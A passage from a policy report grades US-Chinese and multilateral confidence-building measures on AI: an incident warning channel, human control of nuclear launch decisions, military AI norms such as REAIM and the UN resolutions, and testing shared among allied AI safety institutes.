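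The days before the call are more worrying. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that wind had blown off course. An uncrewed vehicle straying into another country without orders is very close to the kind of accident an AI incident channel is for. The balloon reached American airspace on 28 January, but China did not explain it publicly until 3 February, the day after the Pentagon revealed its presence. Someone in China should have been able to warn the United States days earlier, unless China's account is false, in which case a warning line would have carried a false message.

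So the balloon case is better evidence that a government will fail to send an early warning than that it will refuse to receive one. But it is only one case, from a period when relations were poor and most contact between the two armed forces had stopped. Their contacts have since grown, including talks on crisis communications in November 2026.

The US and Chinese militaries have also been slow to complete an agreement. After Xi's visit in September, China revealed a planned memorandum on preventing accidents between them. The Korea Times cites a November report in the *South China Morning Post* that the two sides were still working to finalise it and that differing views within the US administration had slowed progress. Slow progress on the AI channel might therefore reflect how the two governments handle such agreements more than anything specific to AI.

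### Other lines that could carry a warning

No other pair of governments appears to have announced a dedicated line for AI incidents. That is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since allies could have arranged one privately or could use existing contacts. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents draws mostly on news reports, so governments aren't using it to warn each other.

Cyber security offers closer precedents. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange arms-control notices around the clock, for urgent messages about cyber incidents. The Obama administration reportedly sent a warning over that link in October 2016 about interference in the American election. A UN directory of national contact points for cyber incidents opened in May 2024.

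The United States and China have also built a similar line before. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for problems with requests for help against cybercrime, and it was in place by the end of 2016. The cabinet-level talks that went with it lapsed after 2017. If the cybercrime hotline's pace is typical, an AI channel announced in September 2026 isn't late yet. It is about to be late by the standard of the 1963 hotline, which opened ten weeks after its memorandum, because the AI channel reached ten weeks on 4 December.

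Given these precedents, AI may not need a separate line. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers has committed a cyber intrusion, and a cyber contact point could pass on the news. The contact point would be less useful if the receiving government asked whether a person ordered the intrusion, whether the model might do it again and whether copies are running elsewhere. Only the developer can answer those questions, if anyone can. A sensible compromise might be to send AI warnings over an existing cyber or military link and have AI specialists on call to deal with the answers.

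### How far the two measures have got

**The crisis hotline is graded "stated".** The American and Chinese accounts both describe an agreement to establish a channel, but there is no published procedure, responsible office or first test. The grade is slightly generous because the official wording refers to a communication channel, not a line for emergencies, so "discussed" would also be reasonable.

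**Incident sharing** is also graded "stated", and the official wording fits this measure better. OpenAI's report to Canberra doesn't raise the grade to "used", because the warning came from a company and the measure covers what governments tell each other.

Little has happened since September to raise either grade. Three days after Bessent's speech of 10 November, VOA noted that his remarks didn't make clear whether the channel was operational. The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November brought general promises. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's readout mentioned greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. Neither UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* nor VOA's later report on the meeting mentions the incident channel.

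Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed that some minimal limits on AI would be valuable. Asked what the minimum would be, he replied that they hadn't discussed definitions, 張 reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He was talking about limits on the technology, not incidents, but a warning channel also needs definitions.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. But the next step wouldn't require much more trust. Both measures would count as "set up" if the two governments each named an office, agreed on a few example incidents that would call for a message, and exchanged one test message.

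## Human control of nuclear and major military decisions

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised in Lima on 16 November 2024 to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Governments can make this promise in one sentence, whereas a warning line requires staff and equipment. Of the thirteen measures, this one has the clearest path from published proposals to a statement by two rival leaders. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that Xi and Donald Trump had gone further and agreed to keep humans involved in all major military action, but the public evidence for that agreement is much weaker.

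### From two proposals to a three-power promise

Horowitz and Scharre made the proposal in a January 2021 paper for CNAS, an American think tank. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise the government, made it in its final report that March. The commission wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and then to press Russia and China to do the same. It admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought they might still be stabilising.

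Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair, had once run CNAS, so the two groups weren't entirely separate. The commission described human authorisation as existing American policy, and mostly added the advice to state this publicly and ask rivals to match it.

In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes the phrase as French and British policy. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 has similar wording, which also applies to a president's decision to stop using nuclear weapons.

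These three governments are allies, and none feared that another would let a machine decide to attack it. Their promise became useful for building confidence only when they asked their rivals to join. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

That sequence closely follows the commission's advice, but this doesn't prove that the advice caused it. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022 and worked there on policy for new technologies, so he could have brought the idea with him. Under the test used for the other measures, the influence of both proposals counts as "possible", though the case for the commission is somewhat stronger because its plan included the approach to Beijing.

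### What the two presidents said in Lima

The American and Chinese governments both reported that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American version is in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, published it alongside the Chinese version in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024). The Chinese readout covers AI more briefly, but a spokesperson supplied the missing details the next day in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

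| Subject | White House readout | First Chinese readout | Chinese overview, 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems and making AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Care in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

On military AI, the White House wrote that both leaders wanted to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's first readout did not mention the subject, but a Chinese spokesperson addressed it within a day, using nearly the same adjectives as the White House.

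The nuclear sentence doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but it appears in a paragraph about AI. Neither president explicitly promised to do anything. They agreed on a need, which is a little weaker than saying "we will", and the two governments did not sign a joint text.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a transcript of questions and answers after the meeting, Biden's national security adviser said the United States and China had never made this statement before. A reporter asked how China's position had changed, given that it had recently refused to join a REAIM text with similar language. Sullivan replied only that the two countries had no such agreement at Woodside a year earlier and now had one.

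Officials probably didn't work out the sentence at the AI talks in Geneva that May. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report, notes that those talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. The separate official talks on nuclear arms had also stalled.

### What the sentence covers

The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in a long process. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from Singapore's RSIS, describes nuclear command, control and communications as connected systems for detecting attacks, planning, supporting decisions, managing forces and carrying out orders. AI could be used in any of these systems while a person still makes the final decision.

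The texts differ a good deal in how much of the process they reach:

| Step | Three-power promise, 2022 | Lima, 2024 | UN resolution, 2025 | Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports an incoming attack | Yes, as "informing" a decision | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Software suggests targets or a response | Yes, as "informing" a decision | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A leader decides to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably, as a major military action |
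| Forces carry out the order | Yes, as "executing" a decision | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Forces launch a conventional strike | No | No | No | Yes, if it is "major" |

Press accounts often overstated the agreement's scope. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2026 that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, which would also rule out AI in warning systems and planning, but neither government announced a commitment that broad in Lima.

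The omission of conventional strikes is serious because an autonomous system could help start a nuclear war without controlling any nuclear weapons. For example, if an autonomous aircraft bombed a radar station that a country used to watch for nuclear attack, that country might reasonably fear that a nuclear strike would follow.

The sentence is also ambiguous about decisions that a leader makes in advance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, and by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. A government that built a similar system without the officers could argue that the leader who switched it on had made the decision. The phrase "human control" counts against that argument, because nobody would be left to stop the launch, but the two governments have never published a definition of the phrase.

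### A false warning and a human decision

Suppose a country's warning software combines satellite and radar data and reports with high confidence that five missiles are incoming, when there are none. An officer passes the report to the president, who has perhaps ten minutes to decide, sees no reason to doubt the software, and orders a launch.

This launch is consistent with the ordinary reading of the Lima sentence, since a human decided to use nuclear weapons. A critic could reply that someone acting on false information from a machine isn't really in control. It is reasonable to want the sentence to mean that, but that reading would oblige both governments to set standards for warning systems, and neither has suggested that it agreed to any.

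The three-power promise does better because it covers actions "critical to informing" the decision, and a warning is one of them. People would have to be involved in producing the warning as well as in acting on it. But an officer who glances at a screen and presses "confirm" would count as involved, and the wording can't ensure that the officer has the time, independent data and standing to disagree.

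In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned partly that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov could not order a launch, only inform the people who could, so the best-known example of human judgement in nuclear warning falls outside the part of the process that the Lima statement covers.

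Software that performs well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the software detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. These numbers are invented, but the calculation holds for any others:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 1%

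On an ordinary day, about 99 alarms in 100 would be false. In a crisis, when leaders might put the chance of attack that day at one in a thousand, the same alarm would imply about a 91% chance of a real attack. With the same software, the probability is higher because leaders already considered an attack more likely. In practice, a crisis might also produce more false alarms as the other side moves its forces in unusual ways, which would make the 91% estimate too high.

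AI makes some of this worse. RSIS points out that an adversary could tamper with the scarce training data and that operators under pressure may over-rely on advice that looks more objective than a person's. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA something similar about commanders in wartime, but added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. AI could also help, for instance by comparing several sensors and flagging a warning that only one of them supports, and a ban on AI in early warning would rule out that use.

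The gap matters more as forces become more ready to fire. According to the Reuters report, the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, with many of its weapons at higher readiness. A country that can fire before incoming missiles land depends more on its warning system than one that plans to retaliate only after an attack.

### Russia and the United Nations

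Russia is not a party to the three-power promise or the Lima statement. It has also moved away from the other half of Horowitz and Scharre's nuclear proposal, a ban on uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced a successful test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead. Poseidon could still be compatible with a promise like Lima's if a person ordered its launch.

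Mexico and other countries took the issue to the UN General Assembly that autumn (NHK, *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, 2025). The Assembly's disarmament committee approved their draft resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

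The resolution isn't binding, but it asks for much more than the Lima statement did. It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including any part that uses AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies requiring this and tell others how they carry them out. The preamble lists several of the dangers in the false-warning case, including flawed or misleading outputs, automation bias and less time to respond. The resolution also explicitly calls for confidence-building measures on the subject.

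None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. RSIS gives their reasons:

- Russia voted against and thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France voted against because the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. The text does mention benefits, but for disarmament and its verification.
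- China abstained, for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers.
- Pakistan abstained, arguing that the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose. India abstained too.

Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. Four governments declined to support a resolution that quotes their own promises. Their refusal suggests that they want to interpret "human control" for themselves. It doesn't withdraw the promises, because they objected to other things, and the resolution's demand covers whole systems that they may want to automate in part. None of the 118 supporters has nuclear weapons, so their votes don't show how anyone will control a launch. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step, still limited by rivalry and the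 divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

The 2026 NPT review conference was another chance to write the principle into a text that both nuclear and non-nuclear states accepted. It ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), and so produced no agreed commitment on AI. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without consensus. The General Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on its agenda for the autumn of 2026, but press coverage gives no clear sign of a second vote.

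Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, after the first meeting of all three. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* adds that they pledged closer cooperation on AI, among other subjects. Neither report mentions a promise to keep humans in control of launches. If the dialogue takes place, it could still provide the discussion among nuclear powers that Russia said should come first.

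### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The next day Bessent gave CNBC his account of what Trump and Xi had agreed in their own meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carries his words, in which "SI" means AI. He described the agreement in three ways that don't mean the same thing:

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." This would cover a drone choosing a target.
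- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This leaves smaller actions open.
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A general could satisfy this by approving a campaign and leaving every later strike to software.

Unlike the Lima agreement, all three extend beyond nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and Bessent's first version describes the machine as making the decision. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of whether one approval would be enough for a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each attack. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

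China has not publicly confirmed any of the three versions. In Shenzhen, Xi made a general call for AI that "always remains under human control", as Global Times translated it. He may have had weapons in mind, among other things, but the Czech report notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems.

Xi had also said nearly the same thing two months earlier. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that at the White House in September he called for AI development to be "always under human control". If his words in Shenzhen were a standard line, they are poor evidence that he had just agreed to something new about armed forces.

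Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. Trump could have proposed a rule for military action and Xi could have agreed in general terms, with each side then reporting the exchange in the way that suited it. The main difference from Lima is that in 2024 the Chinese ministry added the missing sentence on military AI within a day, but no such addition has come to light in 2026. VOA confirms that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

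### Did Lima forbid anything?

The obvious objection to the Lima statement is that neither country gave anything up, because neither meant to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. Sullivan came close to conceding this the same day, when he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. Outsiders also can't check the promise, so a government that changed its mind could secretly alter its system without withdrawing the statement.

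Sullivan defended the Lima agreement by saying that the two countries needed to "start somewhere". He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI agreeing on almost nothing in either field. In 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times that Lima had been "a breaking of the seal", showing that the two governments could do something on AI. It was arguably their first substantive agreement on AI. Both had joined the Bletchley Declaration and supported each other's UN resolutions, but at Woodside their presidents had only agreed to talk.

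The negotiations suggest that China gave something up by agreeing to the sentence, since it could have agreed at Woodside if it had thought the sentence empty and harmless. Sullivan explains China's caution by saying that officials in Beijing tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. If so, China's concession was to accept an American idea, and its nuclear plans may not have changed at all. China could also have been withholding its agreement to trade for something else.

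A better argument for banning what nobody wants yet is that states find it easier to give up an option before an armed service has built a budget and a doctrine around it. In 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, when none of them had any there. Governments' intentions on AI could change, particularly in a country that comes to doubt whether its weapons would survive a first strike and wants a faster response. A leader who then proposed an automatic launch system would have to abandon a public commitment to human control.

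There is less evidence that the Lima statement led to more agreements. Sullivan said at the time that he had no assurances about what the next administration would do with it, and the next notable step, the promise of an incident channel, came 22 months later. By then a new president was in office and Mythos had alarmed both governments. That alarm explains the renewed talks better than the Lima statement does. The statement's clearest later effect is probably its mention in the UN resolution, in which the Assembly urged other states to make similar declarations.

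### Separate grades for 2024 and 2026

**The Lima understanding is graded "stated", from November 2024.** Both governments published matching accounts. The American half arguably merits a higher grade, because in December 2024 Congress included in the annual defence act a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But a statement of policy is weaker than an order, and China has published no comparable law or order.

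The Trump administration hasn't publicly withdrawn from the Lima understanding. Bessent's interview is mild evidence that the administration accepts the principle, because any definition of a major military action would include a nuclear launch.

The Shenzhen understanding is graded "discussed". One American official described it on television, and the Chinese account shows only that the presidents talked about human control of AI in general. The grade would rise to "stated" if China published a sentence accepting human involvement in major military action, even if it did not define "major".

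## Norms for military AI

The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Most military AI is used for more ordinary tasks, such as picking out possible targets in drone footage or recommending a course of action to a commander. Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that states publish principles for using such systems responsibly, and Puscas later suggested that states agree on shared principles. Governments have since written four sets. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in February 2023, but neither has endorsed the latest, from February 2026.

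### Four texts in three years

The first summit of REAIM, a Dutch and South Korean initiative, ended in February 2023 with a short Call to Action. There, the US State Department proposed its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published the final version that November. REAIM summits in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026 each produced a more detailed text.

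| | The Hague, February 2023 | Political Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | More than 50 | 47 in November 2023, 54 by March 2024 | More than 60, of more than 90 present | 35 of 85 present on the day, 45 by July 2026 |
| United States | Yes | Yes, as author | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No |
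| Most concrete commitment | Write national strategies and principles | Be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways | Keep humans in control of nuclear decisions | Build testing into the rules for buying weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Nothing in the final version | Human control of actions that inform or carry out a decision to use them | Nothing |
| Confidence-building | No measures listed | States release information on how they carry out the text | States should develop such measures | Four kinds of voluntary measure |

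Sources disagree about whether China endorsed the first summit's text. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report from A Coruña, Waldersee (2026) does not count China among the endorsers of either earlier summit's text. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), China endorsed the first and declined to endorse the second. RSIS is probably right, since it treats each summit separately and press reports from 2023 also counted China among the endorsers.

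The Political Declaration's ten measures include legal reviews, operator training, senior officials' oversight of high-consequence systems, and testing throughout a system's life. The text, which the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* prints with a commentary, also calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control". The February 2023 draft had a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions, in the same words the United States, Britain and France had used in 2022. The State Department dropped it from the final version, perhaps to attract more endorsers. The Seoul text, which China declined to join, restored the wording, but the A Coruña text left it out again.

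The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that reported in September 2025, recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text left this out, which didn't surprise RSIS, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. By RSIS's count, the text took up only two of the commission's five core recommendations. It also omitted a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

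### How a government joins

A government endorses one of these texts by notifying the host, or the State Department in the case of the Political Declaration, which then adds the country to a public list. The government doesn't need a parliamentary vote and can join months later. No inspector or committee checks what its armed forces do afterwards.

The A Coruña text is also loosely worded. In the version that REAIM (2026) published as *Pathways to Action*, the endorsers "invite all stakeholders, as applicable", including states and therefore the endorsing governments themselves, to take a list of steps. The Political Declaration is a little firmer because its endorsers say they will carry out the measures and release appropriate information about how they do so.

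### The Political Declaration after 2024

Support for the Political Declaration grew quickly at first. By 22 November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). On 19 and 20 March 2024, the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting for all endorsing states. The meeting had 161 participants from 60 countries, and 54 states had endorsed the declaration by then, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

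States at the plenary planned three working groups. The United States and Bahrain would lead one on assurance, meaning testing and other ways to show that a system does what it should. Canada and Portugal would lead one on accountability, and Austria one on oversight. The groups gave officials a reason to keep meeting between summits, which REAIM had not done. They also gave states with little experience of military AI a chance to learn how others test it.

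**No public sign of a plenary or working-group meeting in 2026 has turned up.** The groups may still be meeting privately, and no public American withdrawal has turned up. But the Declaration depended on the State Department to convene its members, and since 2025 the United States has opposed or avoided similar efforts elsewhere, so it seems fair to treat the Declaration as dormant. Like the AI talks agreed at Woodside, it depended heavily on one administration.

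### Confidence-building in the A Coruña text

The A Coruña text is the most relevant of the four here, because it contains a short catalog of confidence-building measures. The endorsers agreed that states should undertake them voluntarily, to reduce the risk of "misunderstanding, miscalculation, and unintended escalation". It lists four kinds:

- sharing information on national policies, oversight and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, where national security allows
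- encouraging joint seminars, table-top exercises and the exchange of lessons
- exploring visits to one another's facilities or centres of excellence, where feasible
- considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis

The wording gets weaker down the list. States would share documents but only "consider" a way to communicate in a crisis, the measure most likely to matter between rivals. Elsewhere, the text encourages each government to name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, and suggests directories of contacts. These are small steps, but they would at least give a foreign ministry someone to contact with a question about another country's drone.

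Puscas's list may have influenced this part of the text, since Yasmin Afina, another UNIDIR researcher, advised on the A Coruña process. That is an unusually direct connection, but seminars, exercises and crisis communication are common ideas, so the resemblance is weak evidence and this report rates the influence as "possible".

Pakistan, Türkiye and Britain all endorsed the A Coruña text, although they had disagreed about confidence-building measures and binding law in the 2023 UN talks on autonomous weapons. Puscas records that Pakistan wanted binding rules as well as confidence-building measures, Türkiye wanted to give confidence-building priority, and Britain argued that a binding instrument couldn't adequately serve the same purpose. Agreement on the measures in the text therefore doesn't settle the argument over a treaty.

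### Why support rose and then fell

Support grew from more than 50 states in The Hague to more than 60 in Seoul, even though China dropped out. Regional consultations between the two summits probably helped, because they involved governments from Africa, Asia and Latin America that had contributed little to the first text. China may have dropped out because it objected to the nuclear wording, but this is less clear, since two months later in Lima it accepted a narrower sentence on the same subject.

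The fall in A Coruña looked worse on the day than it does now. Waldersee reported 35 endorsers, RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. That is still well below Seoul. Delegates and observers gave several explanations:

- **Relations with Washington.** Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the possible annexation of Greenland among the causes.
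- **A more specific text.** Afina said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a document that doesn't bind them.
- **Fear of falling behind.** The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.
- **Lost time.** The hosts had planned the summit for the second half of 2025. RSIS thinks some of the momentum went during the delay.

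Brekelmans's explanation, the prisoner's dilemma, fits some commitments better than others. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the rule whatever the other side does. That could be true of a promise to slow an attack down so that a person can check every target. It fits testing and training less well, because an army that skips them may find its own weapons fail in battle. The main drawback of a testing rule is delay, which a government that expects a war can find very hard to accept.

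Afina's explanation fits the wider record better. The civilian AI summits gained signatories as their texts lost content, while fewer governments endorsed REAIM's text once it became more detailed. Two series of meetings are too few to prove that support depends on vagueness, particularly since the American government changed during both, but governments probably pay some attention to the wording.

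Countries that have not endorsed the A Coruña text do not always want to avoid limits. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand have not endorsed it, but they were among seven countries that in 2026 proposed negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. They may have found the text too weak or not worth the trouble of endorsing.

### The General Assembly takes up the subject

States also discussed such norms in the UN General Assembly from 2024, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes these discussions as a new forum. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started REAIM, also sponsored the Assembly's resolutions. RSIS therefore rejects the theory that the UN drew support away from A Coruña, and sees the resolutions as a way to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. Even so, a government could reasonably have decided that voting for the UN resolutions made it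 unnecessary to support A Coruña.

The votes below took place in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee.

| Autumn | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Against | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 165–2–6 | North Korea, Russia | The secretary-general collected states' views in a report |
| 2025 | 166–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Three days of consultations in Geneva in June 2026 |
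| 2026 | Adopted, count not confirmed | Not confirmed | Possibly a "structured dialogue" |

The 2024 figures come from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. For 2025, Klare gives 166 votes in favour and the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's newsletter, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, gives 163, but the difference doesn't affect the result. According to a United Nations transcript, 63 states had already joined as co-sponsors when the Netherlands and South Korea presented the 2025 draft.

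The resolution asks little of armed forces. Under it, states should pursue efforts to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, including the legal and humanitarian ones. The United States still opposed it in 2025. Klare reports that the American delegation, which had voted for a similar text a year earlier, said the new one risked leading to a global regime for "centralized control over a critical technology". China did not oppose the text in either year, so on this narrow measure it has been more willing than the United States.

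The United States did not take part in the UN consultations on military AI held from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such meeting under UN auspices. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. The participants didn't agree on a measure, but most thought further consultations would be useful.

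The American absence was awkward because US forces had used an AI system, Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. A government with some of the most recent experience of AI targeting in a large air campaign was therefore not there to explain how its officers check the software's suggestions.

The UN adopted a South Korean-led resolution on military AI for a third straight year, according to a South Korean government report of 2 November 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The government tagged the report "structured dialogue", which may be the next step after the informal talks in Geneva. It is unclear whether the United States voted against the resolution again.

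### The parallel talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons for longer, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group decides by consensus, so the main military powers take part, but any one of them can block a result. In November 2026 a conference of the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

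REAIM's hosts can publish a text without Russian or American consent, but they can't make either country join. In the UN General Assembly, a majority can pass a resolution over objections, and the vote shows who objected. A separate resolution on autonomous weapons has received 163 votes, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Majorities that large put some pressure on the powers outside them, but there is little sign that Russia or the United States has changed its policy in response.

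### Norms without the main military powers

A critic could say that these texts build confidence where it is least needed, since 24 of the 45 states on the A Coruña list belong to NATO. The countries whose AI systems worry other governments most are missing. The list includes Ukraine but not Russia, South Korea but not North Korea, Pakistan but not India, Armenia but not Azerbaijan, and Morocco but not Algeria. In each pair, the state that accepted the principles learns nothing new about how its rival will behave.

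Greece and Türkiye are the main exception. Both are in NATO but have long disputed airspace and sea boundaries in the Aegean, and a Greek pilot died in 2006 when Greek and Turkish fighters collided. Cyprus, which Türkiye doesn't recognise, is also on the list. If Greek and Turkish officials exchanged their methods for testing uncrewed aircraft, as the text suggests, each side would have a better idea of what errors the other's aircraft might make. Neither government appears to have announced a plan to do this.

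Defenders of the norms see them as a way to shape what governments require of suppliers. Most states will buy military AI from abroad, and many haven't yet decided what to require. The A Coruña text encourages governments to put testing requirements into their procurement rules and to limit each system to the uses it has been tested for. A defence ministry could then demand test results before signing a contract, and the supplier could show the same results to its next customer. The voluntary text might therefore affect weapons made in a country that never endorsed it.

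This reply has some force because the endorsers include arms sellers as well as buyers. Türkiye, an endorser, exports armed drones on a large scale, and a Turkish company makes the Kargu-2, the drone at the centre of the dispute over Libya. South Korea, also an endorser, is a large arms exporter. Ukraine and Morocco, which are endorsers too, have bought Turkish drones.

Using arms purchases to promote these norms has several weaknesses. A small country with an urgent need has little power to set conditions, and sellers outside the group can offer the same capability with fewer questions. The buyer must also be able to understand the test results, which is why the text emphasizes training and sharing knowledge. Careful purchasing can make a country's own weapons safer without necessarily reassuring its neighbours, who would also have to see the results. A published contract that cites one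 of the four texts would make the case much stronger. For now, it is reasonable to hope that arms sales will work this way over the next decade, but the critic is mostly right about confidence between rivals today.

### The grade

**Norms for military AI are graded "stated" from February 2023.** The Hague text is the vaguest of the four and the only one that both the United States and China endorsed. Russia hasn't endorsed any of them. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 doesn't change the grade, because China hasn't confirmed the military part.

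Among its own endorsers, the Political Declaration counted as "set up" in March 2024 because it had a convening office, plans for working groups and a first meeting. Without evidence of later activity, it drops back to "stated". The A Coruña group could reach "set up" without the great powers if its members named their national contacts and began exchanging their methods for legal reviews.

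## Sharing tests and evaluations among allied institutes

Governments have mostly published promises about military AI, but AI safety institutes have gone further with three proposals from the 2023 workshop: shared evaluations, shared datasets and joint red teaming. By July 2025, institutes from the United States and friendly countries had run three joint exercises, none involving China, in which they tested the same models on the same tasks and compared the results.

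### From two countries to ten members

In April 2024, the American and British governments signed a memorandum on testing advanced AI. The text, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, committed their institutes to joint research, at least one joint test and a shared approach to evaluating models. The US Department of Commerce also announced plans to exchange staff. The joint test would use a publicly accessible model, which made the promise easier to keep because neither institute would need a company's permission or have to reveal a secret.

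Elmgren and Guest note in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that other institutes signed similar two-country agreements that year. Ten institutes and government offices then met in San Francisco and, on 21 November 2024, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its members were from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They described themselves as technical organisations, and the network has no authority over AI companies. None of the members is from a rival of the United States, though not all are from allies in the strict sense.

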